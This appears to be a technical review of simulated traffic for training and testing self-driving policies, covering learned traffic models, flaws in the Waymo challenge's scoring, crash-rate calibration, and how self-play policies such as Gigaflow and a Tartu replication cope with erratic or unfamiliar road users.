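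Collision penalties can also make rollouts more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their model with two simple reinforcement learning methods, which cut its collision rate from 12.4% to 8.7% with one and 7.5% with the other. The rollouts were still about 2.8 m from the recorded path on average. But the distance of the closest of the 32 rollouts for each scene rose from 1.3 m to at least 2.0 m, because fewer rollouts strayed far from the average. A third method, which penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, reduced collisions to 9.3% and kept more variety. Baidu's training includes a similar restraint, but the team reports only the average distance.

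### How the realism challenge keeps score

The standard contest for learned traffic models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A model gets the map and one second of a recorded scene, and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring, which compares nine features of the simulations with the recording. Four describe speed, turning and their rates of change. Three concern other road users: the distance to the nearest one, time to collision, and whether a collision occurred. The last two are the distance to the road edge and whether the vehicle left the road. The 2025 version adds red-light violations.

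For each feature, the scoring program sorts the values from the 32 rollouts into a histogram and looks up how probable the recorded value was. The overall score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} w_j\, m_{ij}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the likelihood score for feature $j$ in scene $i$, $N$ is the number of scenes, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Collisions and road departures have extra weight.

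Thirty-two rollouts are too few to measure small probabilities. If a model gives some behaviour a 1 in 1,000 chance per rollout, there is a 97% chance that none of the 32 will show it. Any rare behaviour that the histograms do capture then has little effect on the score, because the score is averaged across scenes. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a driver who runs a red light. A model that makes this impossible loses at most 0.0001 of its score, whereas the two best entries that Wang, Wang and colleagues list from April 2025 were 0.002 apart.

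A model can score fairly well without reacting to anything. When Wang, Rahmani and colleagues applied the same scoring to recordings from Singapore, vehicles that kept their speed and direction scored 0.61, while the recorded drivers' movements, rounded to the steps the simulator allows, scored 0.81.

Rollouts that avoid a recorded collision score lower, because they make the recorded outcome look improbable. This is defensible for a real crash, since a realistic model should give it some probability. But Wang, Wang and colleagues found a scene in which sensor noise had made a recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. Their original model left the road in 6.7% of rollouts and scored 0.700. After reinforcement learning, it left the road in 0.5% of rollouts, and its score fell to 0.550.

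They estimate from a manual review that about 6% of validation scenes have this problem, which would mean around 2,600 false collisions in the set's roughly 44,000 scenes. The whole dataset probably contains no more than about 15 real crashes, even counting those of the vehicles around the recording car. A model can therefore gain far more by reproducing sensor errors than real crashes. Wang, Wang and colleagues did most of their tests under the 2024 rules and report that the organisers intended to revise the scoring in 2025.

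### Too many crashes, and the wrong kind

The challenge compares only selected road users with the recording. Wang, Xiang and colleagues counted abnormal events among all moving road users in a sample of Waymo's validation scenes. They compared recorded driving with four learned models, two of which they also tested with a correction called CRAFT. Their count of traffic-light violations includes cars that stay stopped at a green light as well as cars that run a red one.

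| Traffic | Road users in a collision | Scenes with a collision | Road users leaving the road | Scenes with a traffic-light violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.56% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 20.7% |
| Four learned models | 3.1–4.1% | 15.1–36.3% | 2.2–3.8% | 32.7–38.8% |
| Two of them with CRAFT | 2.5–2.6% | 10.8–11.9% | 2.1–2.3% | 25.9–26.6% |

Even the collision figures for recorded driving are far too high to count only real crashes. A car at 30 km/h covers 67 m in eight seconds, and at the crash rate in the 100-Car study, it has about a 0.0002% chance of crashing over that distance. Most of the recorded "collisions" must be tracking errors that make the outlines of two vehicles overlap. The learned models still produce five to eight times as many collisions as the recordings.

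Simulated cars sometimes stop for no apparent reason, partly because the car that recorded the training data couldn't see everything. If a driver ahead braked for an obstacle hidden from its sensors, the recording shows a car stopping for nothing, and the network learns that cars sometimes do this. Wang, Xiang and colleagues used automatic rules to label every step of a large set of rollouts, and the rules marked 13.4% of the steps in the training portion as abnormal. Of these, 38% were collisions, 27% unexplained stops, 15% traffic-light violations, 12% departures from the road, 5% cars jittering back and forth, and 2.5% cars driving the wrong way.

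Real drivers do some of these things. A simulated car that stops on an empty road could prepare a policy for a driver who stops to look for a house number. But no real car jitters back and forth, and in one rollout a simulated car ran a red light and then drifted unnaturally sideways as it turned. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a rarer fault, seen in fewer than 0.5% of cases, in which the network keeps repeating its last move and may drive into an obstacle.

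A traffic model can thus produce too many crashes overall but too few realistic ones. The two problems need different fixes, because removing the sideways drifts does not add drivers who look up too late.

CRAFT uses a second network, trained on the automatic labels, to give each shortlisted token a score $R$ between 0 (abnormal) and 1 (reasonable). It then multiplies the token's probability by $e^{2R}$ and rescales, which raises the probability of a reasonable token relative to an abnormal one by a factor of up to 7.4. With one model, this reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%. But the labels count every collision and red-light violation as abnormal, so the correction also suppresses those that real road users would cause.

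With CRAFT, the same model's score in the realism challenge fell from 0.765 to 0.719. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the scoring, which rewards a model for copying recorded stops whose cause is missing from the data. They show a convincing example, but the rollouts also seem to have become less varied. Without CRAFT, the 32 rollouts were on average 3.9 m from the recorded path, and the closest was 2.0 m away. With CRAFT, the average was 3.5 m and the closest was 3.3 m away, which suggests that the rollouts had become nearly the same.

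### Matching the crashes at a real roundabout

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) built NeuralNDE, described in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, to reproduce both the number and the kind of real crashes. They modelled a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors tracked its vehicles 2.5 times a second. The team also had police reports from 2016 to 2020 and videos of crashes. They used recordings from a second roundabout, in Aachen, Germany, to check the simulation of ordinary driving.

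The main network takes the last two seconds of movement of up to 32 vehicles and predicts a normal distribution for each vehicle's next position. The program then draws a position at random from that distribution. During training, another network learned to tell simulated paths from recorded ones, and the main network learned to produce paths that it would classify as recorded. The resulting traffic was realistic in ordinary conditions, but the vehicles crashed far too often, so the team added two components.

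The conflict critic checks the predicted positions one step (0.4 seconds) ahead. If two vehicles would overlap, it allows the crash with a probability that depends on the type of crash. If it doesn't allow the crash, the safety mapping network shifts the vehicles to nearby positions where they don't touch. The network learned this from a physical rule in which vehicles about to collide repel each other along their directions of travel. It lowered the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

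The team used real crash records to set the probability of allowing each type of crash. They began with one probability $p$ for all types, simulated traffic, and multiplied $p$ by the ratio of the real crash rate to the simulated one, repeating this until the two rates agreed. They then set a separate probability for each type $j$:

$$p_j = p \times \frac{\text{share of type } j \text{ among real crashes}}{\text{share of type } j \text{ among simulated crashes}}$$

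For example, if sideswipes made up 60% of real crashes but only 40% of simulated ones, the probability of allowing a sideswipe would rise by half.

In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types also matched. The team had tuned the model to these figures, so neither result is a prediction.

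Two other comparisons are more informative because the tuning didn't use them directly. The team estimated the severity of each simulated crash from the change in the vehicles' speed, and the distribution of severities was close to that in the police reports. That match is partly due to the tuning, though, because severity depends partly on the type of crash. Simulated near-misses also resembled the recorded ones in the distance between vehicles and in post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it.

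NeuralNDE's crash statistics are more realistic than the way its crashes come about. The model has no variable for driver attention. Its vehicles drive as the main network predicts until a collision is 0.4 seconds away, and a random draw then decides whether it happens. Realistic behaviour in the seconds before a crash matters more than a realistic crash rate for a policy that has to spot an inattentive driver early.

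The match may also not hold once a driving policy joins the traffic, because Yan and colleagues tuned the model to crashes between human drivers. They acknowledge that people may behave differently around a driverless car. A roundabout where drivers give way on entry also can't provide examples of drivers running red lights.

Applying the method elsewhere requires crash records for each site, and many junctions will have too few crashes for a reliable breakdown by type. For larger areas, Yan and colleagues propose using NeuralNDE at junctions and simple rule-based models such as IDM on the roads between them. They demonstrated this with one roundabout and one four-way stop, but used traffic generated by the simulator SUMO in place of real data. The test therefore shows that the method can copy another simulator, which is much easier than reproducing the crashes of a real road network.

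Later work has taken other directions. Wang, Xiang and colleagues try to suppress abnormal events and compare their results with recordings instead of crash reports. Their corresponding author, Xintao Yan, was also first author of the NeuralNDE paper. Several NeuralNDE authors also worked on TeraSim-World (2025), which generates driving scenarios for places around the world. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues caution that TeraSim-World relies on a generative model that may be inaccurate for unfamiliar cities.

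Baidu has far more data than the Ann Arbor team had. By October 2026 its robotaxis had driven more than 390 million km. At the 100-Car rate, human drivers would have about 10,000 crashes over that distance, most of them minor. But Baidu evaluated the simulated road users by comparing them with recorded driving, and it gave no real crash rates.

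## What self-play traffic leaves out

Self-play needs no recordings, so its traffic is free of the sensor errors and unexplained stops that learned traffic models reproduce. Its problem is that every road user is a copy of the policy being trained, so the traffic becomes more competent as training goes on, and the policy learns mostly among drivers about as good as itself.

### How practice removes bad driving

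At the start of a self-play run, the network's parameters are random, so traffic is far worse than on any real road, with cars wandering off the road and into each other. After a crash, training makes the actions that led to it less likely for every car, because they all share one network. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), which trains a driving policy this way, notes that the traffic around each car changes as the policy does. By the time the policy is good enough to learn much from erratic driving, little of it is therefore left in the traffic.

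Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow and tested their driving policy at several stages of training on a motorway where an obstruction narrows several lanes to one. After 100 million transitions (a transition is one step by one road user), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 100 billion, all of them got through without incident. The full run lasted a trillion transitions, so about nine-tenths of it took place in traffic at least this capable, although some harder manoeuvres took longer to master.

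The failures that remain after self-play training are mostly harmless. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a well-trained self-play policy fails mainly by running out of time, because it keeps giving way or gets stuck in a deadlock. Some real drivers are overcautious too, but these failures don't reproduce dangerous behaviour such as running red lights.

Some training methods deliberately remove odd behaviour. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) end a car's run as soon as its goal lies behind it. This makes training more stable and prevents last-moment lane changes, which they call unrealistic. But people do swerve across a lane when they notice their exit too late.

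Standard tests give developers little reason to add disturbances to training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared four versions of self-play on six closed-loop tests. The plain version averaged 93.1, while the three that added perturbations, augmentation or both averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. The gap is small, but a developer guided by these scores would choose the plain version.

### Gigaflow's world

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors, each world with one to 150 road users. The road users start at random places on one of eight maps, which the program stretches and flips into 128 variants, and head for random destinations. They range from 0.8 to 7 metres long, so the same network learns to move as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a large van. The full run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving. It takes under ten days and costs under $8,000, which is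 less than $5 per million km.

To stop all these copies from driving alike, the team randomised their rewards. Each road user earns reward for reaching waypoints and loses it for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, crossing a stop line on red and so on. At the start of each episode, the program draws a new weight for most of these terms. The collision term, for example, is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

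where $v$ is the road user's speed in m/s and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling, so it can learn a different style for each combination. It can't see anyone else's weights or destination, so it has to cope with neighbours whose intentions it doesn't know.

The paper describes the result as a continuum of driving styles, from cautious drivers to others who are likely to run red lights and a "rare few" who are willing to drive against the traffic. The reward weights explain the wrong-way drivers. With average weights, the penalty for driving the wrong way for ten seconds at 10 m/s is about three-quarters of the reward for reaching a waypoint. The penalty falls to less than 3% of that reward with the lowest weight on driving direction, so a shortcut down the wrong side can be worth taking.

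The collision term is less permissive. At 12 m/s, the speed of the red-light runner in our earlier example, the penalty for a crash is between 1.2 and 4.2, while the reward for a waypoint is 1. Even the most reckless driver in Gigaflow therefore loses more in such a crash than it gains from a waypoint. It will accept more risk than the others, but it will still brake or swerve if it can.

Red-light running is also limited in the simulation. The team capped red lights at ten seconds so that drivers with a high weight on stop lines would never gain by ignoring them. A ten-second wait reduces the value of later rewards by only about 3%, so drivers gain from running the light only when the penalty is close to zero.

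The traffic lights may prepare the policy better for a red-light runner. Gigaflow sets the duration of each light's phases independently, switches many lights off and leaves a few permanently green. Crossing streams of traffic can therefore have a green light at the same time, and a policy that relied only on its own green light would crash. But the simulated drivers in the cross traffic are usually watching the road, and a real red-light runner may not be.

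### Drivers who do not see other cars

The Gigaflow team also added two kinds of erratic driver directly. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, which represents inattention and blind spots. Up to 10% brake sharply at random moments and then drive on, like someone who stops without warning or doesn't move when the light turns green. The normal policy controls these drivers the rest of the time.

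The network gets no warning before traffic disappears from its input, and the team excluded these drivers' experience from training. Otherwise the policy could have learned to compensate in ways that a person reading a message does not, for instance by driving very slowly on roads that looked empty in case there was traffic it couldn't detect.

This comes closer to real inattention than anything the reward weights produce. Gigaflow can even generate the most dangerous red-light runner, one who isn't looking. If 10% of drivers care little about stop lines and 5% sometimes fail to see other vehicles, up to 0.5% have both traits. Over 1.6 billion km, those drivers would cover up to 8 million km, and they would fail to see other vehicles for only part of that distance.

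The imitation is still crude, because the simulated drivers lose sight of other vehicles but not of the road or the traffic lights. An inattentive car therefore keeps to its lane and can still stop at a red light, whereas a real driver looking at a phone misses the light too. The paper doesn't report how long the lapses last or how a policy trained without these drivers would perform. Its tests of individual features removed the randomised rewards and vehicle dynamics and the noise in the vehicles' motion, but not the erratic drivers.

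### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow's best-known result is that its cars travel more than 3 million km on average between incidents, meaning any collision or departure from the road. The paper compares this with the human figure of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km.

The traffic in this test was very different from the training traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every driver the maximum weights on collisions, leaving the road and stop lines. They removed the noise from the vehicles' motion, used ordinary traffic lights and limited each world to 50 vehicles. The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and its input showed every other vehicle as slightly larger than its true size, which left a safety margin. The paper doesn't say whether the test included the drivers who lose sight of others, but traffic with them in it could hardly have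 driven so far without a crash.

The figure therefore measures how rarely careful copies of the policy crash into each other, and doesn't estimate how the policy would fare among people. These cars are far too safe to represent human traffic. Drivers in the 100-Car study had some kind of crash every 39,000 km, nearly 80 times as often as the simulated cars.

### Scripted cars and a crash audit

The paper has more direct evidence of robustness. In one set of tests, a scripted car near the ego vehicle either kept a constant speed or made a different manoeuvre, with all other conditions unchanged. The policy changed lanes when the scripted car cut in aggressively, overtook when the car ahead stopped unexpectedly, and moved briefly into the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater.

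These responses are sensible, and nobody had programmed them. But the paper presents them as individual examples and gives no success rate across many speeds and distances. None of the scripted cars ran a red light, and some of the changes weren't dangerous, such as an oncoming car that gave way.

The team also ran the policy through 44,097 eight-second scenes in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, and examined every collision. There were 187:

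- 104 (55.6%) resulted from behaviour of the simulated IDM cars that the team judged unavoidable, such as swerving straight into the ego vehicle;
- 78 (41.7%) were scenes in which the ego vehicle already overlapped another road user at the start, usually a pedestrian;
- 5 (2.7%) were the policy's fault and avoidable.

The policy caused five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes, which is impressive, especially as it had never trained on human driving. The scenes total 98 hours, so the rate is less impressive, at about one avoidable collision every 20 hours. However, scenes from this dataset are busier than ordinary driving, and sensor errors or odd behaviour by the IDM cars contributed to some of the collisions.

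The 104 collisions with IDM cars are more relevant to erratic behaviour. Waymax's IDM cars follow the path of a recorded driver, so they can drive sideways into an ego vehicle that isn't where the recording car was. Many of these crashes must be artefacts. But real drivers also swerve into other cars, and the team relied on its own judgement to class these crashes as unavoidable. A stronger test would have been to put a human driver or another policy in the same scenes and count how many of the 104 crashes they avoided.

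Similar cases turn up in the team's other tests. On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, two of them with vehicles that had violated a traffic light. In CARLA, a fifth of its infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react to the car's evasive manoeuvre. The team argues that a policy could prevent those infractions only by overfitting to the test. That may be true of these pedestrians, but the remaining failures include much of the behaviour that a developer worried about erratic road users would want to study.

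### A replication in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and they hope to use it on a real car there. They trained a Deep Sets network, which is more like Gigaflow's, and a Transformer on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Where their results differ, the table gives Deep Sets first.

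| | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 630 and 57 years |
| Network parameters | 6 million | about 0.6 million |
| Policy-controlled road users per world | up to 150 | 32, some starting parked |
| Reward for a waypoint | 1 | 0.25 |
| Penalty for a collision at speed $v$ | $\alpha + 0.1v$, with $\alpha$ from 0 to 3 | $C(1 + 0.1v)$, with $C$ from 0 to 1 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.32% and 2.20% |

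In Gigaflow, the speed-dependent part of the collision penalty applies to every driver, but Tartu multiplies the whole penalty by the random weight $C$, so a driver with a weight near zero loses almost nothing in a crash at any speed. Drivers with a weight below 0.5 also keep driving after hitting another vehicle, whereas for the others the episode ends. Tartu's other rewards are much like Gigaflow's, with random weights on leaving the road, running red lights, harsh acceleration and position in the lane.

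Sisask and colleagues then checked whether the random weights produced different drivers. In 49% of collisions late in training, one of the vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1. If the weights are independent, only 19% of pairs include such a vehicle. Both weights were below 0.1 in 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. If the 49% includes those collisions, a pair with exactly one weight below 0.1 was between three and four times as likely to collide as a pair with none.

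Reward randomisation therefore does produce dangerous drivers. But when one driver had a low weight on avoiding collisions, the other's weight made little difference, and a driver with a high weight did hardly better than one with a moderate weight. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone. Another possible explanation is that the policy had not learned to drive defensively enough around reckless drivers.

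Their tests of right of way suggest that the policy depends on cooperation. They set up 63 junctions and roundabouts where a car on the main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, even though the other car had the stop line. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one case. The cars avoided collisions by reacting to one another and made almost no use of the right-of-way rule.

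Pulling out onto a main road without waiting works when both cars are driven by copies of the same policy. A human on the main road will usually expect the other car to wait, and may not be watching closely enough to adjust if it doesn't.

The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. Passing behind a pedestrian is safe only if they keep walking, and one who turns back halfway, an earlier example of legal but unusual behaviour, would step into the car's path.

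The policy also developed an erratic manoeuvre of its own. The simulated stop line covered only the lanes entering a junction, so some cars avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team examined in CARLA. Self-play can produce strange driving, but this manoeuvre resulted from a gap in the scoring and has little to do with how people drive.

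Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. The crashes in Waymax are consistent with this. Of 56 failures they examined, 14% happened when a vehicle ahead or to the side braked and the policy hit it, and 11% when the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle did not make room.

It is uncertain whether the same is true of Gigaflow. The Tartu policies had much less training than Gigaflow's and performed far worse. Gigaflow also includes drivers who stop seeing others or brake at random, and the set-up that Sisask and colleagues describe does not. Either difference could explain why the Tartu policies relied on cooperation, but the team never tested the two explanations separately.

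### What a reward weight cannot change

Suppose a driver sees $o_t$ at time $t$ and has reward weights $w$. A self-play policy chooses the action

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, w)$$

A reckless driver differs from a careful one in the reward weights $w$. A distracted driver acts on an old observation, $o_{t-\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time since they last looked at the road. At 12 m/s, a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds travels 24 m before looking at the road again. A drunk driver may react late, misjudge speeds and steer inaccurately, all at once. Changing $w$ produces none of these errors, because with any weights the policy still acts on the current observation and is trained to maximise its reward.

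A car that pulls out because its driver cares little about crashing can move much like one whose driver didn't look, so a policy that learns to leave room for one has some protection against the other. Tartu's most indifferent drivers are probably better stand-ins for distracted drivers than Gigaflow's reckless ones, because they have almost no reason to brake before an impact. Gigaflow's reckless drivers do have a reason to brake, so a policy trained with them may learn to count on a last-second reaction that a distracted driver would not make.

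Random weights also produce less variety than their wide ranges suggest. Shiroshita, Maruyama and colleagues (2020), in *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed that varying a cost function usually produces only minor deviations from the best driving. In Tartu, all drivers with an off-road weight above 0.25 avoided the road edge equally well, so variation among three-quarters of the random draws had no visible effect on that behaviour.

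Variety can also reduce skill. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy with three random weights in the style of Gigaflow. It reached its goal without a collision in 94.7% of cases, compared with 99.3% for ordinary self-play, a loss they call the "diversity tax". Gigaflow trained for more than 600 times as many steps with a larger network, so the loss may shrink with scale.

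Their alternative rewards half of the cars for making their three nearest neighbours less certain about what to do. This raised the success rate slightly, to 99.4%, but the collision rate also rose, from 1.9% to 2.3%. These cars learn to do whatever confuses the current policy, even if a person might not do it.

During training, Gigaflow adds noise to each road user's own state and movement, shows it only the 20 nearest others within 200 m, leaves out their acceleration, and hides about half of the map points. This prepares the policy for uncertain information. The noise and limited vision may seem like human failings, but every driver trains with them and learns to allow for them, for example by keeping a larger gap.

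Noise can even make traffic more orderly. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated drivers to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. They found that noisy perception and traffic density were the two crucial factors in the emergence of road rules such as obeying traffic signals. A driver who can't be sure where the others are has more reason to follow a predictable pattern.

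Human data doesn't supply the missing erratic behaviour either. Rahmani and colleagues warn that self-play can settle on strategies no human would use, and *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads. Some newer systems, such as *TerraZero* (2026), still train without human demonstrations, while *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds as little as 30 minutes of them. Demonstrations can teach a policy ordinary customs, such as who goes first at a junction, but half an hour of them is very unlikely to include a drunk driver.

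Simulations therefore have to model these failings explicitly. *Study on the Impacts of Hazardous Behaviors on Autonomous Vehicle Collision Rates* (2023) models drunk drivers in CARLA with two simple rules. The driver ignores signals and signs with some probability, and every 4 to 10 seconds picks a new speed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal speed. The speed changes look plausible, but neither rule slows the driver's reactions.

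Reaction time needs a model of its own. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews models in which a driver gathers evidence of a conflict and acts once there is enough, so the delay depends on how quickly the danger develops. A model with a fixed delay braked later than people did in real near-misses. In *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025), personality, physical state and attention also distort what each simulated driver perceives and decides. Either approach could make self-play drivers fail in more human ways, provided that training doesn't then teach them to compensate.

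### The case for reliable road users

The learned models in the previous section crashed far too often, but simulated drivers can also crash too seldom. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that a simulated road user should above all be reliable, meaning that it does what the designer intended. If one test scene in ten contains an unintended crash, engineers have to examine each failure to find out whether the fault lies in the driving policy or in the traffic.

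One study trained self-play traffic on 10,000 of Waymo's recorded scenes, rewarding cars for reaching the recorded driver's end point without colliding or leaving the road. In 10,000 new scenes, an average of 0.44% of road users per scene collided and 0.31% left the road. In the study's comparison, this was at least 15 times better than two leading learned models. The cars still crashed about once every 30 minutes, far more often than people do.

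These cars were reliable only in familiar situations. Cornelisse and colleagues altered 13 scenes so that the goals lay behind the cars, as they do for fewer than 2% of the road users in the data. The share of cars reaching their goal fell from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided. The test involved a rare task rather than rare behaviour by other road users, but it shows how narrow the competence gained through self-play can be.

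Simulated traffic can be reliable even if some of its drivers are careless. Cornelisse and colleagues want the road users in a stress test to cause near-collisions dependably, and they object to traffic that crashes too seldom in such a test or too often in an ordinary one. A designer can meet both demands by starting with competent drivers and giving some of them specific, known lapses, as with Gigaflow's inattentive drivers. When the ego vehicle then crashes into one of them, the engineers know that the driver wasn't looking and for how long, which recordings of real traffic seldom show.

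## How trained policies do among road users they did not train with

A policy trained by self-play may drive almost faultlessly among copies of itself and still crash among road users it did not train with. The right fix depends on the cause, which can't be identified from the crash alone.

### Three explanations of brittleness

The simplest explanation for such failures is that the policy never learned what to do in the situation it is in. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) makes this case against policies that only imitate recorded driving, because their small errors can build up until the car is somewhere unfamiliar. Self-play, in which a policy trains among copies of itself, covers far more situations, but only those that the copies get into. If this explanation is right, a policy should fail in any unfamiliar scene, even one where nobody else moves,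 and more varied training should help.

A policy may also identify the situation correctly but act as if the other driver will yield or brake, as the Tartu cars seemed to do when they pulled out of side roads. Such a policy would do well only among drivers who react. More training with copies of itself would not fix this, because the copies always react.

Or the copies may have settled on conventions that nobody else knows. For example, they may have learned that the car nearer to a merge goes first, while people expect the car on the slip road to wait. A copy and a human driver could then collide even if both are attentive and competent. If this is the problem, a small amount of human driving data should help a lot, because every ordinary journey shows the conventions people follow.

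The red-light runner from the earlier example could expose either of the first two weaknesses. A policy with a gap in its experience may brake late or swerve the wrong way. A policy that relies on cooperation may keep going at first, because every copy of itself that it has met in the runner's position braked. Human conventions help little, since people don't expect anyone to run the light either.

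### Half an hour of human driving

For *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026), Daphne Cornelisse and six co-authors trained small self-play policies on Waymo's recorded scenes. Training lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They then tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. In one test, copies of the policy controlled all the other road users, and in the other, those road users repeated their recorded movements.

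Some of the policies also learned from human data. The team first trained an imitator $\tau$ by behaviour cloning on, for example, 200 recordings of nine seconds each, which is 30 minutes of driving. They then trained the self-play policy $\pi_\theta$ with an added penalty for differing from the imitator:

$$\lambda \sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}$$

Here $o$ is what the car observes, $a$ runs over the possible actions, and $\lambda$ is 0.075. The penalty is large when the policy gives a low probability to something the imitator would probably do. Trained on 30 minutes of data, the imitator completed only 37% of scenes safely when the other road users were replayed, but it is still good enough to pull the policy towards human habits.

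For comparison, the team tested SMART, a learned traffic model that predicts motion tokens, after training it further on its own rollouts. A collision counts as "at fault" if the other vehicle was in front of the ego vehicle and the ego vehicle was moving towards it.

| Policy | Human data | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed drivers | At-fault collisions among replayed drivers |
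|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | none | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 9.5% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Training on half an hour of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. A recording that short is unlikely to include any dangerous driving, so the improvement may have come from ordinary conventions, such as how much room to leave and when to wait. This fits the explanation about conventions.

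Policies trained with human data also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for pure self-play policies. A slower car will hit fewer people, and hit them less hard, whatever customs it follows. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. But the policy with 30 minutes of human data left the road more often (1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%), so the share of scenes completed without any mishap barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%.

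SMART has the opposite pattern. When trained on 52 days of data, it did better among replayed drivers than among copies of itself. Lack of experience would explain this, because when SMART controls every car, they can all drift into positions that aren't in any recording. But the comparison among copies may be unreliable, because SMART's cars also left the road in more than half of those runs, regardless of how much data they had trained on.

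The team also trained policies only among replayed drivers, and these were brittle too. They had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove the other cars. Like the self-play policies, they did best among the kind of drivers they had trained with.

### What replayed drivers can test

Replayed cars inflate the number of collisions because they can't brake for the ego vehicle. The at-fault rule excludes the resulting rear-end collisions, which occurred in 0.6% of scenes with pure self-play and 1.3% with the more patient policy, trained with 30 minutes of human data (the second-to-last column of the table minus the last). The at-fault count is still too high because it includes collisions with replayed cars that cut in abruptly, sometimes leaving the ego vehicle no room to avoid them.

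The rule also assigns blame poorly when someone drives erratically. Under it, the ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a red-light runner who crosses just ahead, but not if the red-light runner hits its door, even if a careful driver would have seen the danger and stopped.

Ordinary recordings contain very little erratic driving. The 10,000 test scenes total 25 hours, or about 750 km at 30 km/h. At the near-crash rate from the 100-Car study, we would expect 0.2 near-crashes for the recording car over that distance, or about two if we count ten vehicles around it. The policy trained by pure self-play had about 270 collisions in those scenes. Nearly all of those collisions must have involved people who were driving normally, so the test mostly measures whether a policy fits in with ordinary traffic.

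The team also picked out the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often, and added a test with IDM cars. Pure self-play had at-fault collisions in 4.9% of runs with replayed drivers and 3.8% with IDM cars. This comparison is weak evidence about whether the policy's main weakness is relying on others to brake. IDM cars do brake, but they respond only to what is ahead of them in their lane, and may not slow down for a car about to cross their path.

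The number of training scenes made a much bigger difference. A pure self-play policy trained on 10 scenes had at-fault collisions in 46% of these difficult runs with replayed drivers. The rate fell to 7.6% with 1,000 scenes and 4.1% with 10,000, so gaps in experience evidently caused most of the failures at 10 scenes. Training on 50,000 scenes brought no further improvement (4.9%), but adding 30 minutes of human data lowered the rate to 2.6%.

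### More practice with copies

Longer self-play training may not solve the problem by itself. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained policies for 100 billion steps and tested them along the way in 1,000 Waymo scenes chosen for dense interaction. When the policies drove among copies of themselves, the at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero. Among IDM cars, it was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily with more training. Adding rewards for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

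This result is evidence against the idea that a policy will cover every gap if it trains long enough. Reliance on cooperation and private conventions could each explain it, but we can't tell which from this test, because IDM cars differ from the copies in both reactions and habits. A cleaner test would replay recorded paths of the copies, so that the other cars followed familiar conventions but couldn't make room.

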